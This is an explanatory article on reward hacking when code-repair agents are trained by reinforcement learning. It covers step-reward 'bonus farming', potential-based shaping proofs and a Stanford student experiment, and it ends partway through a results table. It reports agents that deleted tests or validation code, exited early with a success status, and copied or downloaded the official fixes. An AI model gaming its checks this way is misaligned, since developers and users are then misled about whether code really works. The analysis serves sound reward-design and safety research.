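# Reward hacking under dense or shaped rewards in reinforcement learning for code repair

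## Code repair as a reinforcement learning problem

Automated code repair means changing a faulty program, without a human programmer, so that it behaves as intended. The usual check is a set of tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Language models can do this work as agents, issuing a command, receiving the output, and issuing the next command, for dozens of rounds if necessary. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common.

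The simplest scoring rule rewards only a working fix. Some designers also reward steps along the way, such as running the tests or writing a new one. An agent can then learn to collect the rewards for these steps while leaving the program broken. This is one form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

### One repair episode

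Suppose a web shop has a function that calculates how many pages a product list needs. It divides the number of items by the number per page and drops the remainder, so 21 items at ten per page give two pages, and the last item never appears. A customer reports the fault. The agent opens the file, reads the function, changes it to add one to the result, and runs the shop's tests. Now 21 items correctly give three pages, but 20 items also give three, and an old test fails. The agent edits the function again to round the quotient up instead, then submits the code. A grader runs its own tests on the final code, all of them pass, and the agent receives a reward of 1.

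An episode might consist of five actions: read, edit, run tests, edit, submit. The state is everything in the agent's working environment at a given moment, including the files and any running processes. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) treats the full state as hidden because the agent receives only the text that its commands return. The agent therefore acts on the history of commands and outputs so far. The policy is the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given that history. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. The record of a whole episode is called a trajectory or rollout.

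The actions available to the agent vary between systems. Golubev and colleagues gave their agent shell commands, an edit command, search tools and a submit command that ends the episode. The agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) has five tools, for viewing files, editing, running shell commands, running tests and submitting. A dedicated test tool makes test runs easy to count and therefore easy to reward.

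The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$ and $T$ is the number of actions. In the web-shop episode the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the return is 1 when γ = 1 and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, when γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, a fix that took more actions would have a lower return.

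Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, set the discount factor γ to 1 for an agent that repairs failing builds at LinkedIn. A late success therefore earns the same discounted reward as an early one, so the pressure to finish has to come from another part of the setup. Their full system used a step cap, and an episode ended on success, after 50 tool calls, or after 80 minutes. Golubev and colleagues added a length penalty that starts at a set number of steps and grows linearly to −1 at the maximum.

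### Why designers pay for steps

An outcome reward in code repair is sparse, meaning that almost every action earns zero and only the reward at the end is informative. Just before RL began, Golubev and colleagues' model solved 20.5% of tasks on a single try and 43% at least once in ten tries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Results were similar on fresh tasks from the collection that supplied their training problems. They trained on ten attempts per task. At that level of skill, all ten attempts would fail on more than half of the tasks, and identical rewards of zero don't show which attempt came closest.

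An outcome reward alone also does not separate the useful actions in a successful attempt from the wrong or redundant ones. In the web-shop episode, the first edit was a mistake, but the final reward of 1 credits it as much as the edit that fixed the fault. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as a main reason for rewarding intermediate steps.

Each of the common step rewards has a sensible motive. Running the tests seems worth rewarding because it exposed the mistake in the first edit. Writing a test that reproduces the reported fault makes the agent identify the fault precisely. Rewarding each drop in the number of failing tests gives partial credit to a repair that nearly works. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that extra rewards of this general kind help, at least early on. It examined training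 in which the reward for passing tests stayed low and noisy, and concluded that dense extra terms made early training more stable. It also warned that badly weighted terms can outweigh the reward for passing tests, so that total reward rises while correctness barely changes. The extra terms covered format, syntax, similarity and static checks, and the task was writing code rather than repairing it, so the result applies to bonuses for running tests only by analogy.

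Discussions of step rewards often conflate three separate properties of a reward. The first is whether it is dense, arriving at many steps, or sparse, arriving rarely. The second is whether it is given for the result of the episode or for a step taken during it, regardless of the result. The third is whether it is computed by a hand-written rule or by a model trained to judge.

| Reward | Timing | Pays for | Source of the number |
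|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all tests pass at the end, else 0 | sparse | outcome | hand-written rule |
| Share of tests passed at the end | sparse | outcome | hand-written rule |
| Trained judge's verdict on the finished attempt | sparse | outcome | learned |
| 0.1 for every test run | dense | process | hand-written rule |
| 0.1 for the first new test only | sparse | process | hand-written rule |
| Trained judge's score for each step | dense | process | learned |

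Rewarding the share of tests passed gives more information than a 1 or 0, but the agent still receives this reward only once per episode, so it does not count as dense. Process rewards can be dense or sparse, and the difference matters for hacking because an agent cannot accumulate reward by repeating a step that is rewarded only once.

Whether a reward is learned or hand-written does not determine whether it can be hacked. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a repair attempt succeeded, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the test results and −1 otherwise. If such a judge were used as a reward, it could favor attempts that only look successful. *GLM-5* (2026), discussing general RL rather than coding, describes rule-based rewards as precise but limited to what a rule can express, and reward models that score outcomes as more open to hacking. But a precise rule can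 still measure the wrong thing, as a fixed reward for each test run does. *ExecCritic* (2026) instead gives a test-writing agent a graded reward, from −0.2 for submitting nothing to 1.0 for tests that meet its strictest standard for telling good code from bad, with no credit for execution alone.

In 2026, repair agents still get most of their reward from the final test result. Wang and colleagues describe the field this way, and recent technical reports fit their description. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team's grader gives reward on a pass/fail basis, and the team accepts a grader only if it fails the faulty repository and passes the repaired one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) bases reward on compilation and unit tests, with 64 attempts per task. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) set the reward to the fraction of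 target checks passed, or to zero if the patch breaks any test of existing behaviour. Under this rule, the first edit in the web shop would have received no reward. Developers also add smaller terms, many of them penalties. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) penalises attempts that exceed the turn limit and malformed tool calls. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it rewards coding style and communication, and penalises length and poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

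### PPO, GRPO and policy entropy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains two things at once: the policy, and a critic that estimates the return still to come from a given state, written $V(s)$. After each action the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then adds up $\delta_t$ for the current and later steps, giving later steps less weight, to get the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability far in a single update, which is why the method is called "proximal". A step reward enters this calculation at the step that earned it. If the critic gives the state the same value before and after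 a test run, and γ = 1, a bonus of 0.1 for the run gives $\delta_t$ = 0.1, and that term pushes the policy towards more test runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) chose PPO partly because it can penalise one bad tool call without penalising the whole attempt.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the critic. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares their total rewards. In the form that Golubev and colleagues give, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

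$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $R^{(i)}$ is the reward of that attempt, $\bar{R}$ the group's mean, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the attempt receives this same number. If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73.

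If four attempts all fail and each test run earns a bonus of 0.1, attempts with zero, one, two and five test runs get rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The attempt with five test runs gets an advantage of about 1.60. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the difference in test runs so much that it affects the policy almost as strongly as a real repair. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 would not change the advantages in this group, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. On hard tasks, where every attempt in a group fails, the bonus is the only remaining learning signal.

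Some systems omit the division, including *ExecCritic* and *GLM-5*, whose objective for agent training only subtracts the mean. In the example, the advantages would then be 0.75 for the real repair and 0.3 for the failed attempt with five test runs, and a smaller bonus would at least provide weaker reinforcement. Neither algorithm is the settled choice for repair agents. Zhu and colleagues tried both and kept GRPO because it did better in preliminary runs.

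Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\log \pi(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$. Five equally likely actions give an entropy of about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If one action takes 96% and the other four share the rest equally, entropy falls to about 0.22. Some decline is a normal part of learning. Entropy collapse is the case in which the policy narrows so early that it stops trying alternatives, and Golubev and colleagues use a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, meant to prevent it. *LEGO-RL* (2026) plots entropy next to reward and response length over the course of training. Entropy on its own is ambiguous, though. It falls when an agent settles into a good repair routine, and it also falls when an agent settles into running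 the tests forever.

### Exploiting step rewards and exploiting the outcome check

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. In code repair, this can happen in two distinct places.

An agent can exploit the outcome check by getting the grader to accept a patch it should reject or reward one that the agent copied. *Coding or Cheating?* lists changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. When Zhu and colleagues extended training from 1,000 to 3,000 steps, the agent reached a 65% success rate by removing validation code. Agents also look for existing fixes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports agents that copied the official fix from a project's version history, and the Qwen3-Coder-Next developers found that after they had removed the obvious traces, agents learned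 to reconnect to GitHub and download the fix. In *The Verification Horizon*, a model trained without monitoring passed the tests through a flagged shortcut on 28.57% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks.

An agent can also exploit the step rewards without exploiting the outcome check. In the web shop example, with γ = 1, a cap of 50 actions and a bonus of 0.1 for each test run, the honest five-step repair earns 1.1. An agent that runs the tests fifty times and never touches the code earns 5.0. The highest return, 5.6, comes from fixing the fault, filling the spare steps with test runs, and submitting on the last step. The repair still adds to the return, but its share falls from about nine tenths to less than a fifth, and repairing code is much harder to learn than rerunning the tests. Repeating rewarded actions without advancing the repair is called bonus farming. Wang and colleagues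 describe a version of it in their setting, where an agent could rerun one test command several times to satisfy a judge that checks for repeated attempts at a fix.

*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, an attempt that passes the tests without really solving the task. That covers outcome exploits well, but not bonus farming. In the farming example, the tests correctly fail all fifty times, yet the agent still receives the step reward. Stronger tests, hidden tests and a locked version history would not change that. A remedy has to change the step reward itself, for instance by potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a score of the state.

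The two exploits also affect training metrics differently. Cheating the outcome check raises the measured success rate, so the training curves look good and the exploit goes unnoticed until somebody reads the patches. Bonus farming raises total reward while the success rate stalls or drops, which developers can easily spot if they plot the two separately but can easily miss if they watch only total reward.

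## What shaping theory predicts about step rewards

Bonus farming predates language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and, in their first experiments, did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost none on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle.

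A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short track. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. If the designer adds 3 to each forward move, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, while going straight to the goal earns 106. Without a time limit or discounting, an agent that keeps moving back and forth exceeds that total after 107 rounds and can continue indefinitely.

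A bonus for running tests shortens the circle to a single action, because a test run leaves the code as it was.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this problem. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

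$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential can be any function of the state. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses that reward if it moves back.

Consider an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The move into $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the discounted return, and the move out of $s_1$ contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens at every state in the middle, so only the two ends survive. This is a telescoping sum, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for episodes of finite length:

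$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts there. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping shifts the return of every episode from that start by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, so the best policy under the original reward is also the best under the shaped one, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

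Ng and colleagues' result also holds action by action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best $Q^*$ available in the next state. Klassen subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adds and subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation. The outcome is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with the solution

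$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a given state, so the best action doesn't change. On the bicycle track, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 make a forward move worth 2 and a backward move worth −4. Moving forward and then back therefore loses 2, the same as without a bonus.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but gives the agent information earlier. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, since the agent could then judge a move from the next reward. Designers don't know that value, but they can estimate it. In a grid world where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the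 number of flags already collected. In code repair, the number of failing tests is a similar rough measure of distance, and reproducing the fault or finding the right file would be subgoals like the flags.

The potential-based form is also necessary, but only in a restricted sense. Ng and colleagues showed that for any added reward without this form, someone can construct a task in which it changes the best policy. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular repair task. For example, a tiny reward for the first test run is harmless if the best policy runs the tests anyway. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call the result a partial converse, because the proof assumes a good deal about which transitions the task allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes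 to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer can therefore defend a bonus that isn't potential-based, but only by examining the task, which a potential-based term doesn't require.

### Reward cycles in code repair

Suppose an agent has at most 20 steps. It earns 1 for submitting a correct fix and 0.05 for each failing test that an edit removes. One test fails at the start. An honest agent edits the code, removes the failure, submits, and earns 1.05.

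Now suppose the agent finds a helper function on which four passing tests depend. It breaks the function, which incurs no penalty, and then restores it, which makes the four tests pass again and earns 0.20. Each round takes two edits, so ten rounds fill the episode and earn 2.0, but the original fault remains. The agent could earn more by repeating the cycle for nine rounds, fixing the fault with the nineteenth step and submitting with the twentieth, for a total of 1.80 + 0.05 + 1 = 2.85.

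This bonus has the same defect as the bicycle reward, because the agent gains when the code improves and loses nothing when it gets worse. It still seems more sensible than a reward for running tests, since it rewards a measurable improvement in the code. Shaping with the potential Φ = −0.05 × (number of failing tests) and γ = 1 would instead give −0.20 for breaking the helper and +0.20 for restoring it, so each round would total zero, however many tests the agent breaks.

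A bonus for testing can take the same form. Let Φ be 0.05 if the agent has tested the current version of the code, and 0 otherwise. The agent then earns 0.05 for testing an edited program and loses it at the next edit, which creates an untested version. It also loses any bonus it still holds when it submits the code, since the final state needs a potential of zero. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones over a short episode.

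| Action | 0.05 for every test run | 0.05 for the first test run after each edit | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Run tests again | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Run tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Submit | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

Rewarding only the first test run after an edit stops an agent from collecting reward by rerunning tests on unchanged code, but the agent can still alternate test runs with meaningless edits, such as adding and deleting a blank line. Ten such rounds take 20 steps and yield a total reward of 0.50, while the potential-based version gives no reward for them.

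A potential-based bonus cannot give the agent a lasting preference for testing. If the best policy under the outcome reward submits without running the tests, the best policy under the shaped reward does too. A designer who wants more testing than the outcome reward justifies, perhaps because the grader's tests are weak, has to change the objective and accept the resulting risk.

Existing bonuses can be converted into potential-based ones instead of designing a potential from scratch. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this for intrinsic motivation bonuses, which reward things like exploring unfamiliar states. In two small grid environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training. These results show that the conversion can work, but they are weak evidence about repair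 agents because neither environment resembles a code repository.

### When another bonus is worth more than stopping

A repair agent also has to decide when to submit. Suppose that submitting now would succeed with probability $p$ and earn 1 on success. The agent could instead take one more step, collect a bonus $b$, and submit afterwards. If the extra step leaves the code unchanged, the two choices are worth

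$$\text{submit now: } p \qquad\qquad \text{one more step, then submit: } b + \gamma p$$

The extra step is worth taking when $b + \gamma p > p$, which rearranges to

$$b > (1-\gamma)\,p$$

With γ = 0.99 and an 80% chance of success, any bonus above 0.008 is enough to delay submission. With γ = 1, which Zhu and colleagues used for their build-repair agent, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive bonus is enough. In a reward with several parts, such as an eight-term repair reward, $b$ is the total reward for the step after all penalties.

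The threshold falls as $p$ falls, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep an agent from submitting when it is bad at repair or the task is hard. Because the extra step does not change $p$, the agent then faces the same choice and makes the same decision. If there is no step cap and γ is below 1, collecting the bonus forever earns $b/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds $p$ exactly when $b$ is above the threshold.

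A step cap changes the conclusion. Suppose γ = 1, the cap is 20 steps, each verification action earns a bonus of $b$ = 0.05, and the current code is correct with probability $p$ = 0.5. Submitting takes a step, and code that the agent never submits earns no outcome reward. Submitting at once is worth 0.50, and farming the bonus for all 20 steps is worth 1.00. Farming for 19 steps and submitting on the twentieth is worth 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. As in the web-shop example, the best policy is to farm until the last step and then submit, which holds whenever $p$ is greater than $b$. The optimal policy under a badly designed bonus would therefore waste a lot of computing time, but its success rate could remain respectable. An agent that never submits has not found the optimal policy, so its behaviour needs another explanation.

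Part of the explanation may be that the agent cannot time its last step. Suppose it doesn't know how many steps remain, and submits with the same probability $q$ at every step. With a cap of $T$ steps its expected return is

$$J(q) = \big[q\,p + (1-q)\,b\big]\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-q)^t$$

Differentiating the expected return at $q = 0$ shows that a small chance of submitting at each step lowers the return whenever $p < b(T+1)/2$. In the example, this threshold is 0.525, just above the agent's success probability of 0.5. A 5% chance of submitting at each step gives an expected return of about 0.93, compared with 1.00 for never submitting. An agent that tracks how many steps remain before the cap avoids this problem, and a language model can in principle do this by counting the steps in its history.

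The other part is how the agent learns. Early in training, $p$ may be as low as 0.02. Submitting at step 5 then earns 0.02 on average and gives up 16 bonuses worth 0.80. Even on the last step, a bonus of 0.05 is worth more than submitting, so training makes submission less likely at every step. Submitting at step 20 might become worthwhile later, but the agent would have to try it to find out. A policy with the same chance of submitting at every step submits at step 20 in at most 1.9% of episodes, and only some of those submissions succeed. If the agent stops submitting altogether, it no longer receives the outcome reward and has no signal that would improve its repairs. Outcome gating, which withholds process reward from attempts that fail, removes this early advantage of farming.

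Imitation learning offers a close parallel. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined methods that train a network to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and use its output as the agent's reward. One common formula for that reward is always positive. Standard implementations assign zero reward after an episode ends, so the agent gains by staying in the episode even when the expert would have finished. Another common formula is always negative and encourages the agent to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues called these effects reward bias and corrected them by also learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode.

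This survival bias arises because the agent controls how long the episode lasts. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy. In code repair, the agent can end the task by submitting, so a constant bonus at each step rewards delay. The imitation experiments used simulated bodies rather than programs, and they do not establish how strong the effect is for language models. They do show that positive rewards that stop when the episode ends can create the bias, even without a bonus for any particular action. A penalty for each step reverses the incentive, but a large one could make an agent submit before it has tested anything.

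### The potential of the final state

The guarantee of potential-based shaping depends on how the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should prefer the second. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has a potential of zero, shaping changes these rewards to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10.

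The cause is the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ in the shaped return, which depends on the agent's actions because they affect where the episode ends. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a state where the step cap cuts it off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

This problem arises easily in code repair because an episode can end with any number of failing tests. Suppose twelve tests fail at the start and Φ is again −0.05 times the number of failing tests. The agent can attempt a real fix, which succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise leaves all twelve failing, or it can write special cases that make eleven tests pass but never amount to a correct fix. Under the outcome reward alone, attempting the real fix is worth 0.20 and the special cases are worth nothing. If the designer leaves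 the final potential as it is, shaping reverses the order, because the real fix is then worth 0.2 × (1 + 0.60) = 0.32 and the special cases are worth 0.55. If the final potential is set to zero, shaping adds 0.60 to every attempt, so the real fix is again worth more, at 0.80 compared with 0.60.

Many designers would find this correction strange, since an agent that submits the program untouched also gains 0.60. Adding 0.60 to the potential of every state except the final one removes that gain. The agent then earns 0.55 while it removes eleven failures and loses 0.55 on submission, so it keeps no credit for partial progress. A designer who wants it to keep some credit is choosing a graded outcome reward, such as the share of tests passed. That may be a good choice, but the shaping theorem no longer applies.

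The designer must also use the same score for a state when the agent enters and leaves it. If some tests pass or fail at random, running them twice on the same code can give two different scores, and the difference doesn't cancel. Storing the score on entry and reusing it when the agent leaves avoids this.

### Why potential-based shaping cancels out of GRPO

GRPO's reliance on whole-attempt rewards creates a problem for potential-based shaping, which follows from the telescoping sum. The derivation below is the author's own.

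Let attempt $i$ have the unshaped return $R^{(i)}$. Set γ = 1 and give every final state a potential of zero. All the attempts begin from the same repository with the same task description, so they share the starting state $s_0$. The shaped return of each attempt is

$$\tilde R^{(i)} = R^{(i)} - \Phi(s_0)$$

The group's mean falls by the same amount:

$$\operatorname{mean}(\tilde R) = \bar R - \Phi(s_0)$$

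Subtracting the mean from each return removes $\Phi(s_0)$:

$$\tilde R^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}(\tilde R) = R^{(i)} - \bar R$$

Shifting every return by a constant doesn't change the standard deviation either, so each attempt has the same advantage as it would without shaping, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. If all the attempts fail, all the advantages are zero, and the potential provides no learning signal, however well the designer chose it.

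When designers use GRPO on whole-episode returns, a correctly built potential-based term therefore has no effect on training. The theorem's guarantee does not cover any step reward that does affect training.

The cancellation depends on comparing whole episodes. If an algorithm gives separate advantages to individual steps, the terms in the middle can still matter. PPO does this through its critic. A shaped reward gives immediate credit for a good move while the critic is still inaccurate. Once the critic has learned the shaped values exactly, $V_{\text{shaped}}(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$, and substituting this into PPO's one-step error gives

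$$r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t)-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \delta_t$$

The potential cancels out here too. Shaping helps PPO only while the critic still has something to learn. In a long repair task, that might be most of the training run.

A mismatch in the discount factor can undo the cancellation in GRPO. Suppose a designer copies the shaping formula with γ = 0.99, while the training code adds up rewards without discounting. The sum of the shaping terms is then

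$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The second part depends on the path. With ten failing tests and Φ = −0.05 per failing test, each idle step adds 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 to the total, so a hundred idle steps add as much as half a repair. A reward that looks potential-based would then reward the agent for doing nothing. Similarly, according to Grześ's analysis, leaving γ out of the shaping term in discounted training removes the general guarantee.

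### Which rewards can be hacked at all

The shaping theorem concerns the best policy, but training usually stops somewhere short of it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared a proxy reward, used for training, with the true reward across a whole set of policies. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy π. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

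$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

This definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of reward hacking because it requires the true return to fall. An agent that adds useless test runs to a successful repair raises the proxy but doesn't meet the definition, whereas an agent that replaces the repair with test runs does.

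Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable when the policy set includes all stochastic policies, which are rules that assign probabilities to actions. The exceptions are a reward that gives every policy the same return, and a proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Stochastic policies can shift these frequencies by small amounts, and outside the two exceptions, some small shift raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

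Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero falls under the exception, because it subtracts the same number from the return of every policy with the same start. The bonus for removing failing tests does not fall under it, because moving from the honest repair to ten rounds of farming raises the proxy return from 1.05 to 2.0 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0. Skalse and colleagues also found that less trivial unhackable proxies exist if one considers only a finite set of policies. This result helps little with language-model agents, because training can adjust their action probabilities almost continuously.

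The definition is too broad to separate tolerable step rewards from dangerous ones. Suppose an agent earns a single bonus of 0.05 for its first test run. A policy that repairs half of its tasks without testing earns 0.50 on average, and one that repairs 49% and always tests earns 0.54. The proxy return rises while the true return falls by one percentage point, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The definition applies the same label when an agent farms step rewards for ten rounds and repairs nothing.

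For the size of the possible loss, the total bonus available in an episode is more informative. Suppose every bonus is positive or zero, their sum can never exceed $B$, and γ = 1. Let $p^*$ be the best achievable success rate and $\hat p$ the success rate of the policy that maximises the shaped return. That policy earns at most $\hat p + B$. It must also earn at least $p^*$, or the more successful policy would beat it. Hence

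$$\hat p \ge p^* - B$$

A single bonus of 0.05 can lower the optimal policy's success rate by at most five percentage points. A bonus of 0.05 on each of 20 steps gives $B = 1$, and the bound then no longer rules out an optimal policy that never repairs the code. Even with the single bonus, the bound applies only to the best policy under the shaped reward, and an agent that learns to collect the bonus before it learns to repair may never reach that policy.

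## A controlled experiment in which verification bonuses ended repair

Two Stanford students, Luca Wheeler and Jack Lofwall, ran an experiment in 2026 that resembles this last case. They trained small controllers to repair Python programs and rewarded them for testing as well as for a working fix. Most scored well early in training, but by the end none repaired anything. Their write-up, *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, is a student report for a reinforcement learning course, listed in Stanford's *cs224r final projects* as a custom project without an award. The experiment is small, but each controller chooses among eight named actions, so changes in behaviour are easy to see in the action counts.

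### A small controller over a frozen model

Wheeler and Lofwall froze the language model that wrote the code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and trained a separate network, the controller, to choose each step. An episode begins with a faulty program and part of its test suite, and at each step the controller picks one of eight actions. Five call the language model to make a minimal edit, refactor the code, write a new test, criticise the code or revise it. The other three are inspecting the program, running the tests and stopping, which need no model call. An episode ends when the controller stops or after 20 steps.

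The controller receives 30 numbers as input, not the code or the text of the tests. Twenty-four of the numbers encode its last three actions. The other six give the number of failing tests, the latest change in that number, the number of steps taken, the number of tests written, whether the code has a syntax error, and whether the tests have run since the last edit. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units turns these inputs into a probability for each action and the estimate of future reward that PPO uses. The network has 6,729 parameters, about a millionth as many as the language model.

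The tasks came from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems with an enlarged set of tests. Wheeler and Lofwall used 100 problems for training and 29 for evaluation, and left another 29 untouched. Within each problem, the controller could run 70% of the tests, and they reserved the other 30% for the final evaluation. Each training run lasted 62 updates of 64 steps, or about 4,000 steps, and they used five random seeds for each reward.

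The language model does the repairs, so the controller only has to learn when to ask for an edit, when to test and when to stop. Because the model can solve most of these problems in one attempt, a high score is weak evidence of what the controller has learned.

### Three rewards for the same task

The sparse reward was 1 if the controller stopped with all the visible tests passing, and 0 otherwise. An episode that reached the step cap received 0, even if the code was correct by then.

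At the end of each episode, the cost-aware reward subtracted 0.1 for every 2,500 tokens the language model had used and 0.05 for every five test runs. An episode with 5,000 tokens and five test runs would lose 0.25. Wheeler and Lofwall meant this to give failed episodes different scores, with higher scores for those that used fewer tokens and test runs.

The shaped reward combined the sparse reward with eight terms meant to encourage careful checking:

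| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each failing test removed | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Stopping without having tested | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

These reward terms look reasonable. The largest bonus is a tenth of the reward for a working fix, and half of the terms are penalties, including one for repetition and one for redundant tests. Wheeler and Lofwall expected the controller to learn to check its own work carefully.

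The sparse reward hardly changed the controller, which made extra rewards tempting. At the end of training its entropy was still 1.969, compared with 2.079 for a policy that chooses all eight actions equally often. Wheeler and Lofwall call this "actor freeze". They suggest that at most one non-zero reward per episode gives PPO too little to learn from, and add that 4,000 steps is a very short run. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) start from a similar difficulty, the weak feedback that code agents often receive in RL.

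The freeze was probably less extreme than their main diagnostic suggests. They measured how far each update moved the policy, using approximate KL divergence, and found it was about 1/8,000 of the target. But this target is a ceiling, used to stop an update early (OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization*). The measurement also came from the last five updates, when the learning rate was almost zero. The average over the full run was about 50 times larger, or roughly 1/160 of the ceiling.

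They also match the freeze to a failure that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call premature convergence in *EPO*. The match is doubtful because the *EPO* abstract uses the phrase for agents that commit early to flawed, low-entropy strategies, whereas the sparse controller stayed close to random.

### Final scores

Wheeler and Lofwall compared the three trained controllers with a direct call to the language model, a controller that picks actions at random, and a hand-written routine that edits the code, runs the tests, and stops as soon as they all pass.

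| Condition | Pass rate | 95% interval | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
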